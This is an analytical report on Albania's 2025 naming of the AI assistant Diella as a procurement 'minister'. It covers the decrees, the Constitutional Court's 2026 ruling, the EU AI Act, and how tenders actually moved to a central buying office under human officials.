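# Edi Rama's appointment of Diella, an AI "minister" for public procurement in Albania

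## What Rama announced on 11 September 2025, and his reasons

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced a software assistant called Diella as a member of his new cabinet and said that it would take over decisions on public tenders. No other country had given software a place in its government. Diella is named after the Albanian word for sun, and the government presents it on screen as a woman in folk dress. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's computer systems, built Diella and launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services.

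### Albania in 2025

Rama leads the Socialist Party and has governed since 2013. On 11 May 2025 the Socialists won a fourth consecutive term, with 83 of the 140 seats in parliament. According to AP's *Albania's leader says his new anti-corruption 'minister' is an AI* (2025), that was enough to govern alone and pass most laws, but ten seats short of the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. The main opposition, a coalition around the Democratic Party of former president Sali Berisha, won 50 seats and rejected the official result.

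The Socialists had campaigned on joining the European Union by 2030. According to observers from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), the opposition replied that all the talk of Europe distracted voters from living standards, corruption and democratic backsliding.

The announcement could draw attention away from widespread corruption in Albania. Several former ministers were in prison or on trial, Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). A former deputy prime minister had fled the country. Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana and a close ally of Rama, had spent seven months in detention awaiting trial on charges of corruption and money laundering.

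### How a tender works, and what the EU asks

A tender is the procedure in which companies submit competing bids for a public contract. The public body first writes a specification (for a road, its length and surface, for example), the conditions bidders must meet, and the criteria for choosing among bids. It then publishes a notice with a deadline for bids. An evaluation commission, made up of officials who are legally responsible for the decision, rejects bids that fail the conditions and ranks the rest on price, or on price and quality together. The losing bidders have some time to complain before the winner signs the contract. Someone then has to check that the road matches what the state paid for.

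A dishonest official can rig any of these stages. An official can write the specification so that only one company's product qualifies. A commission can reject the cheapest offer over a missing document, and after the contract is signed, an inspector can approve work that the contractor never did. Albania's contracts for roads, hospitals and energy projects are worth billions of euros, and Tirana Times counted procurement among the country's most scandal-prone sectors.

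The EU negotiates with a candidate country chapter by chapter, and Chapter 5 covers public procurement. To close it, a candidate must bring its law into line with EU directives and show that its authorities apply that law in practice. The directives oblige public bodies to advertise contracts openly, treat bidders from every member state equally and give losing bidders an effective way to challenge an award. They also call for electronic notices and bids, but not for software to judge the bids. Albania's negotiator for the chapter, Reida Kashta, also heads the country's Public Procurement Agency. Rama appeared alongside her at a press conference on procurement reform that the Albanian Government published.

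### From Berat to the party assembly

Rama had raised the idea on 18 July, at a meeting with technology workers in the southern city of Berat. He said that AI could soon become "the most efficient member of the government", and that Albania might one day have a ministry run entirely by AI, with "no nepotism or conflicts of interest". He invited the developers to build an AI model that would select a minister of state for artificial intelligence, and called this a first step towards a government of AI ministers under an AI prime minister. *Albania eyes AI-run ministry as PM Rama pushes digital governance* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) described the proposal as only a concept at that stage. Eight weeks later, Rama named an AI system as a minister without first using a model to select one.

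Rama made the announcement in a speech to the Socialist Party's assembly in Tirana, which he opened by talking about the detained mayor. In the passage that SCAN TV carried in *The SP Assembly with the Municipality of Tirana begins*, he defended his reform of the courts, saying "we have consciously removed the hands of the executive" from the selection and dismissal of prosecutors and judges. He then described a similar change for tenders, in which ministers would give up their power over contracts.

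The new cabinet had sixteen ministers, eight women and eight men. Nine had served in the previous government, according to Albanian Times' *Edi Rama unveils new cabinet*. Belinda Balluku remained deputy prime minister and minister of infrastructure and energy. By January 2026 she faced a case over alleged mismanagement of state funds in large infrastructure projects, and denied any wrongdoing. Besides the sixteen there was Diella, "the first member who is not physically present".

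The fullest English account of what Rama said about Diella's job is bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025), which drew on the Albanian broadcaster Top Channel. Rama called Diella a "servant of public procurement" and told the delegates that decisions on tenders would be "taken outside the ministries" and go to Diella. He said tenders would become "100% incorruptible" and every public fund that went through one would be "100% legible". He called this "not science fiction, but the duty of Diella". By "legible", he seems to have meant that anyone could trace the money.

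Diella's place in the cabinet was the only part of the announcement that took effect immediately. Politico reported, in wording relayed by the news site Periskopi, that tender decisions would move to Diella "step-by-step", and bne IntelliNews also described a gradual transfer. Rama's promise of tenders "100% free of corruption" applied to the end of this process. In these accounts, he did not say when that would be, which tenders would move first or how many steps there would be.

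Much of the early coverage left out Rama's plan to make the change in steps. AFP, in a report printed by Dawn, wrote that Diella "will be entrusted with all decisions on public tenders". A Reuters report, published by The New Daily as *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025), said Diella would manage and award every tender in which the government hires private companies. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) also said the bot would award them all. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) went furthest, saying Diella's role was to eliminate "human involvement in the bidding process". These were forecasts, and they were not far from what Rama had promised, but someone reading them on 12 September could easily have concluded that a machine was about to start awarding Albania's state contracts.

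On 18 September, Rama told parliament that he regretted "the serious misunderstandings surrounding her role and the expectations from her". He had some part in them, since he had announced the appointment and the 100% promise together and called a plan that had barely begun "not science fiction". By the time of the speech, he was also describing a different job. On 11 September, reporters had taken care to explain that Diella was not a minister for AI. *Albania appoints world’s first AI minister to fight corruption* (Turko, 2025), for instance, described a virtual official who would oversee procurement. In the Albanian Government's published text of the speech, Diella is "the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". Rama gave it the task of spreading AI through every ministry, with the help of an "accelerator" that would recruit engineers from Albania, the diaspora and abroad. He listed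 the fight against corruption among the uses of AI, but did not mention tenders when he introduced Diella.

### The case for a minister without cousins

Rama gave most of his reasons for trusting software with contracts in remarks before and after the speech. In a British radio interview later in September, which Euronews Albania reported in *Rama*, he said that Diella does not sleep, tire or care about getting fired, and "has no personal interests". He added, "She has no cousins—and that is a big problem in our country." He had already told the Berat meeting in July that AI ministers would have no cousins to hire. In January 2026 he made the point more generally, telling the New York Times in an interview reprinted by the Albanian site Alfapress that in Albania "we are all related".

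Rama's argument is that corruption enters a tender through the people who decide it, because they have relatives to help, interests of their own and jobs they are afraid to lose. Software has none of these, he reasons, so if it makes the decisions, a briber has nobody to approach.

This diagnosis has some merit for a small country. Albania has fewer than three million people, and a rule that officials must step aside whenever they know a bidder is hard to apply where officials and bidders went to the same schools and attend the same weddings. Larger states can often find an evaluator with no connection to any of the companies. If Rama is right about how closely Albanians are related, Albania often cannot, and an evaluator without family ties would be worth having even if it judged bids no better than a competent official.

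The premises still don't fully support the conclusion, because they concern only the person who picks the winner. Other people write the specification and inspect the finished road, and they will still have relatives they could favour even if an AI evaluates the bids. Diella's makers and operators also have relatives and jobs, and a briber who can no longer approach the commission may try them instead. And because the transfer is gradual, officials will go on deciding some tenders until it is complete, so the promised 100% cannot be reached before then.

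Rama is right that software would not give in to a minister's pressure for fear of being fired, as an official might. But the fear of losing a job or being prosecuted also gives officials a reason to stay honest. Software has neither fear, so it lacks that reason too, and a human being still has to answer for the award. "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella," wrote one Albanian on Facebook, whom Tirana Times quoted on the day of the speech.

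Rama's best evidence is e-Albania itself. At a later event for start-up companies, he recalled that people used to queue for hours to get a birth certificate and then "even pay a bribe" for it, according to a transcript published by the Albanian Government. He said that the state now delivers 95% of its services online, and that with no clerk at the counter there is nobody to pay. Removing the clerk does prevent this kind of bribery, but the reasoning applies only partly to tenders. A citizen is entitled to a birth certificate, so the portal only has to find the record, and automation took away a clerk's power to delay something the law already guaranteed. In a tender, several companies want the same contract, and somebody must judge whether an offer meets the specification and whether a suspiciously low price is credible. Moving the award to software means writing those judgments into rules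 or leaving them to a model.

His second reason was speed. In the radio interview, he called technology and AI a blessing for countries like Albania, which had to "recover the decades we have lost". At the start-up event, he argued that Albania would have stayed far behind in an age of linear progress, but that digital technology let it leapfrog. This argument supports using AI widely and soon, and would hold even if Diella did nothing about bribery. At the same event, he said that the AI minister "will not make decisions for us", which is hard to reconcile with the assembly speech.

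### The European timetable

In the assembly speech, Rama set himself the goal of concluding the accession talks within 27 months, by December 2027. All 27 member states would then have to ratify Albania's entry before the end of his term, in time for membership by 2030. The Socialists' 55-page programme, summarised in the Albanian Times article *Socialists present 55 page governing program for fourth mandate*, sets the same two dates and places targets on the rule of law and corruption under the heading "European Albania".

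The pace was ambitious. Albania became a candidate in 2014 but held its first intergovernmental conference with the EU only in 2022 (Lenja, *Albanian Parliamentary Election*, 2025). By October 2025 it had opened 28 of the 33 negotiating chapters, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025), though opening a chapter is easier than closing it. The Democrats said that Albania was far from ready. A commentary from the Institute of Central Europe in Lublin (IEŚ, 2025) called it doubtful that the country could meet all the criteria within five years, citing Rama's controversial decisions and the concentration of power in his hands.

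Corruption was among the main obstacles to Albania's EU membership, and a visible step against it could help win support abroad. Ratification depends on governments and parliaments in 27 capitals, and many of their members know little about Albania beyond its reputation. An AI minister gave them something else to associate with the country. Prosecutions take years, and successful ones put more Albanian politicians in the news for taking bribes, while amendments to procurement law interest almost nobody abroad.

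Rama and his party present Diella as reform, and they can point to earlier, less theatrical work. According to EUISS, in 2023 AKSHI issued a €2.6 million tender for using AI to align Albanian law with EU law, and Rama personally approached Mira Murati, an Albanian-born executive then at OpenAI, about using ChatGPT for the task. Half a year after Diella's appointment, Anliker argued in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that what looked like a public-relations success was part of a larger plan for EU entry.

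Others thought the appointment was mainly for show. EUISS called it an apparent attempt to "showcase innovation and EU-minded modernity" and judged Diella's purpose "largely symbolic and image-driven". Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democrats in parliament, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy". According to Social Europe's *Albania's AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust*, many Albanians saw the appointment as "another empty gesture" from a government they distrusted.

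Rama has openly enjoyed the publicity. At the start-up event he said that he had appointed perhaps seventy ministers without the world's media noticing any of them, and that he was now getting five or six requests a day to talk about this one. "We have stolen the news," he said. He also said the attention had a practical use, because an AI minister puts "psychological pressure" on the human ones to deliver. He can therefore consistently regard Diella as both a reform and a show. The show may well help with the politics of ratification, but it does much less for Chapter 5, where the European Commission will look at Albania's procurement law and at how public bodies award contracts in practice.

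## What the decree and the constitution allow

Diella is not a minister under Albanian law. In September 2025 President Bajram Begaj appointed a prime minister and sixteen ministers, all human, and made the prime minister responsible for Diella. Opposition deputies challenged this arrangement in the Constitutional Court and lost in October 2026, partly because the judges found that Diella was a computer program and held no office.

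### The two decrees

In Albania, the president first appoints the prime minister, whom the party that won the election proposes, and then the ministers, whom the prime minister proposes. Parliament votes on the cabinet and its programme, and the cabinet members take an oath. In 2025 these steps took place between 12 and 19 September, and press reports give several different dates within that week for the clause about Diella.

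Two decrees contain a clause on Diella. The Constitutional Court identified them in an announcement that Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces in full. Decree 331 of 12 September appointed Rama prime minister, and its clause on Diella is Article 2. Decree 333 of 15 September appointed the Council of Ministers (the cabinet), and its clause is the second sentence of Article 1, point 1.

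Article 2 of the decree gives Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence", according to the translation in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet has nearly the same words after Rama's name. The sixteen ministers follow, and there is no entry for Diella.

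Several accounts have the details wrong. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) puts Article 2 in the decree of 15 September. Tirana Times cites an Article 3, in a story dated a day before Begaj signed anything. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, dates the decree to 19 September. According to Periskopi's *Rama Presidencys Vow, New Ministers*, the cabinet decree was read out at the presidency that day, when the oath was taken, so he probably confused the date of the ceremony with that of the decree. He was right, though, that Diella was "not really part of the government".

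Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reported that President Begaj's office said Article 2 of the decree gave the prime minister "a specific function", in line with the Socialist Party's proposal. On Articles 102 and 103 of the constitution, which cover the powers of the prime minister and ministers and who may become a minister, the office said only that the prime minister met their conditions. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to the AP story in Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*.

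Begaj cautiously added a duty to Rama's own appointment rather than naming Diella as a minister. In an earlier dispute between Rama and Begaj's predecessor, Ilir Meta, the Constitutional Court had ruled that appointing or dismissing a minister requires the agreement of the prime minister, the president and parliament (summarized in Periskopi's *Rama-Meta impact on decrees, Constitution clears decision*). If Begaj had named Diella as a minister, all three would have had to accept it, and someone could have questioned whether it was eligible.

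### Twenty-five minutes in parliament

Parliament met on 18 September to debate and vote on the new government's programme. The opposition had already called the decree unconstitutional. Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama played an address by Diella during his own speaking time, explaining that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. The constitution lets ministers take the floor in parliament whenever they ask, but Diella could be heard only because Rama gave up some of his time.

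The avatar appeared on two large screens and spoke for three minutes, as Semini reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025). Opposition deputies banged on their desks, and one threw a book at Rama. The speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, but the programme passed with 82 votes. The Democrats then asked for the session to be repeated, complaining that the Socialists had cancelled the debate.

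Bardhi, the Democrats' leader in the chamber, called Diella "a virtual façade" to hide the government's "gigantic daily thefts". Semini noted that the opposition did not explain how the government would use the software to hide corruption. Sali Berisha asked the chamber, "Who will control Diella?", according to an AFP report on Channels TV.

Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, saw the episode as a distraction. He told DW that Rama had used AI "to create a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's programme or its legitimacy. He was right about the effect, since a government whose election victory the opposition disputed began its term with almost no questions about its plans. It is harder to say whether Rama intended this, because the opposition chose to disrupt the session and the speaker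 chose to close it.

### Can software be a minister?

The address was also the government's reply to a legal objection. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that an AI minister "has no basis in Albania's constitution". He argued that the word "minister" implies a physical person who carries the responsibilities of the post, including accountability to citizens, which an algorithm cannot have. DW added that cabinet members must be natural persons, able to deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility.

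Whoever wrote Diella's script answered that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", but of duties, accountability, transparency and service without discrimination. The writer also gave Diella the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", and claimed that Diella embodied these values as strictly as any human colleague.

A company isn't human, but it can own property and go to court because the law gives it legal personality. So the argument for Diella, read generously as the claim that a minister is whatever performs a minister's duties, isn't absurd. However, no Albanian law has given Diella legal personality.

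Hazizaj has the better argument, although DW bases it on the wrong article, Article 100. That article sets out how the cabinet takes decisions and whose signatures make them valid, which presupposes people who can propose and sign things. The rule on who may be a minister is in Article 103, which allows anyone eligible to be a member of parliament. Members of parliament must be Albanian citizens aged 18 or over. The law firm Akin read the rules in much the same way in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), adding that ministers must be mentally competent, and described the appointment as symbolic.

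The constitution does not mention flesh or blood, but it does require citizenship. The script of the same speech includes the admission "True I have no citizenship".

The appeal to duties doesn't help the government much either, because accountability is one of a minister's duties. Parliament can question a minister and vote the government out, and prosecutors can charge a minister with a crime. The people who joined the cabinet on 19 September swore to carry out their duty "with responsibility". The threat of dismissal or prison has no effect on software that, as Rama himself said, does not care about getting fired. The Socialists lack the two-thirds majority they would need to write an exception into the constitution.

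### The challenge in the Constitutional Court

Berisha announced in September 2025 that the Democrats would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, and accused President Begaj of seriously violating the constitution (Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*). Thirty-nine deputies brought the case, more than the required fifth of parliament. They argued that Begaj had created a new ministerial structure, had given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law, and had bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister. The judges took up the case on the documents alone on 26 May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October.

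The judges found that the court had no power to review the clauses, so they did not decide whether the clauses were constitutional. Epoka e Re's text of the announcement gives their reasoning on each possible ground for review. The court can review general rules, but these clauses affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or bodies. It can settle a conflict of powers between state institutions, but only at the request of a party to the conflict or someone it directly harms, and the deputies were neither. It can also check whether the holder of a constitutional office was eligible for it, but the judges saw no office-holder here, whatever words the decrees used.

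The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the majority described the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity, rights or ability to act independently, so the rules on eligibility and conflicting posts did not apply to it. They also found that it was not a ministry, because it had no organisation, assets or legal liability. The judges called Diella an instrument for processing data in public procurement.

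The majority's reasoning is somewhat circular. If Begaj had appointed a foreign citizen as a minister, the court could have examined the appointment and found it unlawful. But Diella falls so far short of the requirements that the majority would not apply them, so the clauses remain in place. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the clauses down as unconstitutional.

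The court upheld the decrees, but on the ground that Diella is not a minister. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), the judges also stated a general principle that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. That is hard to reconcile with Rama's announcement that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella. The decrees did not give Diella that power, and under the court's principle officials cannot transfer it simply by using the software. Parliament might be able to change the procurement law to allow automatic awards, but the judges did not have to decide that.

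### A company that loses a tender

Suppose a construction company makes the lowest offer for a new school, but Diella's analysis flags the price as too low to be credible. The evaluation commission accepts the advice, and the contract goes to the next bidder. If the company believes the software misread its price list, who is its complaint against, and who hears it?

The company's complaint is against the public body that ran the tender. Under Albanian procurement law, a bidder can take a complaint to the Public Procurement Commission, a review body separate from the officials who judged the bids, and then to the administrative courts. The company cannot sue Diella, which has no legal existence of its own under the Constitutional Court's reasoning. The public body cannot defend the decision by saying that Diella made it, because the evaluation commission is responsible for the decision and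 has to show that it followed the law and the tender documents. EU rules, for example, require a buyer to ask for an explanation before rejecting a suspiciously low price. If the officials skipped that step because the software's output seemed certain, the company has a good case even if it never learns how the software works.

A company would find it much harder to appeal if Diella had scored the quality of the bids. It can prove that a supposedly missing certificate was in the file, but to challenge a score of 62 out of 100, it needs to know how the score was reached. In October 2025, DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. Without such details, the commission might not be able to explain the score either, and would then have to work out its own reasons or risk losing the appeal.

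Responsibility for the error is a separate matter. If the company wins, the public body has to correct the decision. The officials on the evaluation commission are responsible for accepting bad advice, but they may truthfully say that they had no way of knowing it was bad. AKSHI built the system and might have to explain the fault. The decrees make Rama answerable to parliament for how Diella functions, but this is political responsibility for the system as a whole and does not make him personally liable for every bad award. Hazizaj told DW that existing laws on data protection and the civil service only marginally address the problem and do not define who is legally accountable for what an AI system does.

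Rama had already said much the same at the start-up event, where he denied that Diella makes decisions and said "we decide for her!" (Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*). If so, the company can appeal against the officials, who can't use Diella's advice as an excuse. The decision would also still be made by people who might favour their relatives.

### The EU AI Act

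The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Makers of these systems must document how they work, keep records and design them so that people can oversee them. DW wrote that the Act classifies systems like Diella as high-risk, and that a human decision-maker must review and sign off on every algorithm that influences public administration.

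Neither claim fits the text of the Act. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include certain systems in education, hiring, policing, border control and the courts, but not public procurement. The closest entry covers software that authorities use to judge whether a person qualifies for essential public benefits and services, not whether a company should win a construction contract. The Act also has no general rule that an official must sign off on every algorithm in public administration. Its human oversight requirement applies to high-risk systems, and even there it usually means that someone must be able to understand, override or stop the system.

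The classification depends on what the software does, so it could change. If Albania let Diella decide who receives welfare payments, that use would fall under Annex III. For a chatbot that only helps people find documents on e-Albania, the main duty would be to tell users they are dealing with a machine.

None of this binds Albania yet, although the government has promised to bring its laws into line with the EU's. The high-risk duties under Annex III have not started in the EU either, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rama wants to conclude the accession talks by that same month. In the meantime, the EU's procurement directives would be more useful to a losing bidder, because their right of appeal applies whether or not software played a part in the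 decision.

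## What Diella does, and how the plan for tenders changed

Diella helps people use the e-Albania portal. It does not judge bids or award contracts. Rama wants a new AI system to do much of the work on tenders, but in November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, he said the government was only ready to start building it. Meanwhile, the government has moved tenders from the ministries to a central buying office, a change that does not involve AI.

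### The assistant on e-Albania

Diella grew out of a text chatbot called Virtual Assistant 1.0. According to SeeNews' *Albania launches virtual assistant for govt e-services*, AKSHI's director said in a video that the agency had built the chatbot on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that gives customers access to OpenAI's language models. The government planned a second version for 2024, with a voice and a face. According to Media and Information Agency's *AI-based Virtual Assistant 1.0, crucial stage on path towards innovation and transformation*, this version would "independently process and complete the whole application process" for a user.

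That version, Diella, started work on 19 January 2025. The avatar wears the costume of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. According to A2 News' *"Diella", Rama presents the new virtual assistant*, users log in to the portal, open the assistant and ask aloud for a service.

Diella uses OpenAI's language models, and AKSHI wrote the workflows and scripts that guide its replies, according to *Diella (AI system)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. In a system like this, the model can match a request for "a paper that says I'm married" to a marriage certificate. The e-Albania portal then checks who the user is, finds the record and issues the document, as it could before it had a chatbot.

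By September 2025 Diella had registered 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents from the portal carried its digital seal, according to the Albanian Government's profile of it. Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders* gives the officials' figures as about 36,600 documents and nearly 1,000 services. There were about 27 interactions for every document, but the profile doesn't define an interaction. People may have used Diella mostly to ask questions, or they may have needed many messages to get one certificate. In both cases Diella was working as a help desk, and in October 2025 DW still found it to be an avatar that gave simple answers.

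The avatar has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, who has gone to court over their use. According to DW, she argues that her one-year contract of December 2024 covered only the e-Albania assistant, and that nobody told her about the ministerial role. The government has promised 83 more AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament, to transcribe sessions and suggest replies in debates. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* gave the end of 2026 as the expected date.

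### A procurement system still to be built

Rama planned to use AI in procurement before he made Diella a minister. In spring 2025 he said at a Franco-Albanian event that AI would power 95% of the procurement process and that he expected the system to be "fully operational" by the end of 2026. Tirfax News named Microsoft as the partner and reported that the system would remove human contact from nearly every stage. In September he promised that Diella would make the decisions on tenders. The target was still 2026 at a conference in Berlin a month later, according to Periskopi.

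Rama gave up part of the September promise at an event for the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania. He said that the "competent commission" would still take the final decision, using the information Diella provides. The Albanian Government published the speech without a date, but it is almost certainly from the last months of 2025, because ALTAX's *Is Albania really "first in the region" in public procurement?*, a commentary from the end of that year, examines a claim Rama made in it.

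In the same speech, Rama said that Albania was at "an advanced stage" of moving the entire process to AI, with very little human intervention left in the workflow. The two statements are compatible, since software could do nearly all the work and leave the last step to people. The value of their decision would then depend on whether they check the software's work. If three officials receive a ranked list and have only an hour to review it, they will probably sign it.

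Rama was also replying to people, including former Google head Eric Schmidt, who worry that someone could manipulate the algorithm. He said the system would keep all the documents that procurement law requires, and that anyone could go through them by hand. In the Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania*, he extends this right to "any interested party at every step".

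This would be a safeguard for factual questions, since a losing company could see which registry supplied its tax record and whether the record was right. It would help less with quality scores, which even a complete log may not explain. Checking by hand also uses up the time the software saved, so officials are unlikely to do it unless someone complains.

In May 2026 Rama described the design in more detail and made clear that the system did not yet exist. At a press conference, published by the Media and Information Agency as *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, he said that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications. The World Bank had reviewed the specifications and given its "no objection", which a borrower needs before moving to the next step of a project that the Bank helps finance. Rama said the government was "now ready to move into the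 phase of building".

The design starts with a file on every company, which Diella would fill with data from more than 40 public registries. The company would release the file with one click when it wanted to bid. At present companies collect certificates from various offices and hand them in. If the state fetched its own records, officials could no longer lose or alter certificates, and companies could not forge them. This is the most convincing part of the plan, and it requires accurate registries that can exchange data but hardly any AI.

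The more ambitious part would use what Rama called "intelligent algorithms" to draft technical specifications, calculate price ceilings and evaluate offers. He said Diella would do this work "quickly, accurately, and impartially". Notices would follow the EU's electronic formats and appear at the same time on Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's website for public contracts, where foreign companies could find them. Rama said experts from 16 countries that used some AI in procurement had attended a workshop in Albania, but that no other country had linked all the stages.

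He also announced a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, which would operate alongside AKSHI and recruit specialists for this project and others. He promised to pay them better than any company in the market. He did not give a price or completion date for the system, saying only that Albania would enter the new phase during his current term.

In September 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of bringing AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. That is most of a year later than the date Rama gave in spring 2025. The goal is also smaller, because a single tool that checks tax records would meet it without being a fully operational system.

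Ibrahimaj was speaking at the signing of an agreement with UNOPS, the United Nations agency that manages projects and purchasing. UNOPS will give the central buying office six months of technical support to train staff, improve internal procedures and bring its practice closer to international standards. The agreement also mentions wider use of technology, but it is not a contract to build the AI system.

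On 17 November 2026 the government presented a "new model of centralised procurement". 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported that Diella's part in the event was a video message. Rama said the government was ready to start work on the electronic system, almost exactly what he had said in May. In the speech, which the Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he described Diella as "being prepared" to help with specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Six days earlier, 24 Orë had reported in a headline that he aimed for procurement "entirely" through AI.

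Rama also announced a second assistant named Gjoni, a common man's name in Albania. He said it would appear soon and handle "a series of procurement processes", but did not explain which ones or why Diella could not do them. He hoped that once the two had more control of the process, people would accept that the winners deserved to win. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reports that losing bidders would be able to check the record page by page and that humans would still make the decisions.

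The planning part of the November model can start at once. For the first time, the central buying office is taking part while ministries prepare the next year's budget, so it can see what they intend to buy before they need it. Businesses would also learn of the state's needs earlier, Ibrahimaj said, according to JavaNews' *Përmirësohen standardet* (2026). With five months' notice of a road tender, for example, a builder has time to hire engineers and find a partner, and might bid on work it would otherwise have skipped.

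A few days before the presentation, the government approved draft amendments to the procurement law. Rama said the amendments would complete the law's alignment with EU directives. In July, APP (2026), the Public Procurement Agency's impact assessment, had described that alignment as already largely done.

### Tenders leave the ministries

Responsibility for tenders has largely moved out of the ministries, as Rama promised, but it went to officials at the Central Purchasing Operator (OBP in Albanian) rather than to Diella. Rama said that by May 2026 ministers no longer had "any connection whatsoever with tenders".

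The change is less complete outside the ministries. In the anniversary speech, Rama said the main state agencies had also already handed over their procurement, but in May he described that transfer as gradual. Municipalities run their own tenders, and the government cannot order them to stop, though OBP has begun talks with them.

OBP has reported carrying out more than 1,000 procedures for dozens of institutions in two years and saving over €40 million, according to SCAN TV. That is roughly €40,000 per procedure. Buying offices often count the difference between the price ceiling and the winning bid as a saving. If OBP does the same, it can report large savings just because someone set the ceiling too high. Comparing what ministries paid for the same fuel, furniture or roadworks before and after the change would be a better test.

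There are still good reasons to expect a central office to do better. A minister can no longer choose the officials who judge a bid, and staff who run tenders every week learn to write specifications that several companies can meet. Rama said at the anniversary event that many of the faults in Albanian procurement came from a lack of expertise rather than from corruption. OBP's staff could favour their relatives just as the officials they replaced could, so the change does not address his complaint about cousins. But the reform is in place, and any improvement it has brought so far is not due to Diella.

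### One road, from market research to the last inspection

Suppose a ministry will pay up to €8 million for a new ten-kilometre road, and OBP runs the tender. The table compares who would decide at each stage under Rama's promise of September 2025, under the design he described in 2026, and in practice today. The entries for the 2026 design rely on his assurance that people will still make the decisions.

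| Stage | September 2025 promise | 2026 design | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research | Not specified | Officials, with data from the software | Officials |
| Specification | Not specified | Officials, with help from Diella | Officials |
| Price ceiling | Not specified | Officials, after Diella calculates it | Officials |
| Bids | Not specified | Companies bid, Diella supplies their records | Companies bid and supply their own documents |
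| Scoring | Diella | Diella evaluates, the commission can check | Evaluation commission |
| Award | Diella | Evaluation commission | Evaluation commission |
| Appeal | Not specified | People, using the system's record | Public Procurement Commission, then the courts |
| Monitoring | Not specified, though spending would be "legible" | Officials, with tracking by the system | Officials |

Officials first find out what such a road costs and how many companies could build it. Software could do this faster by comparing hundreds of earlier contracts. But if companies overcharged for those roads, the software would treat the inflated prices as normal, and somebody would have to notice the error.

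Engineers then write the specification. An engineer who wants to help a friend could add a condition that the builder must own an asphalt plant within 20 kilometres of the site, knowing that only the friend has one. A program that drafts from a standard text would leave the condition out, and a program that reviews drafts might flag it. But if a person makes the final decision, the engineer can put it back. The software would help most if the system recorded who changed the text and required them to give a reason.

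The price ceiling is the most that the state will pay, here €8 million. OBP publishes its ceilings, such as the one of 11.25 million lek (nearly €120,000) it set in November 2025 for a two-year agreement to furnish offices at a recruitment centre. Serious builders stay away if the ceiling is too low and can charge more if it is too high. Diella's calculation would give officials a starting figure and make it harder for them to pick a convenient one without explanation.

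Three companies bid for the road, at €7.1 million, €7.4 million and €4.9 million. Each must prove that it has the required engineers and machines, which today involves both paper and electronic files. In one furniture tender, OBP checked a company's physical documents and rejected it because it had not met a requirement to employ two qualified carpenters or fitters, with contracts and diplomas as proof. Under the 2026 design, the system could look up the road bidders' engineers itself if the 40 registries cover diplomas and employment.

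Scoring is harder, because the lowest bid is more than €2 million below the next one. The company may have found a cheaper way to build, or it may plan to win the contract and ask for more money later. Officials on the evaluation commission currently make this judgment. In a small tender in late 2025, OBP excluded two companies because their offers were "abnormally low" and chose a third at about 1.5 million lek, or less than €16,000. The notice gave no other reason for excluding them. Under the design, Diella could compare the road builder's prices for gravel, labour and asphalt with those in other contracts and show which ones looked wrong, so the company would have something more specific to answer.

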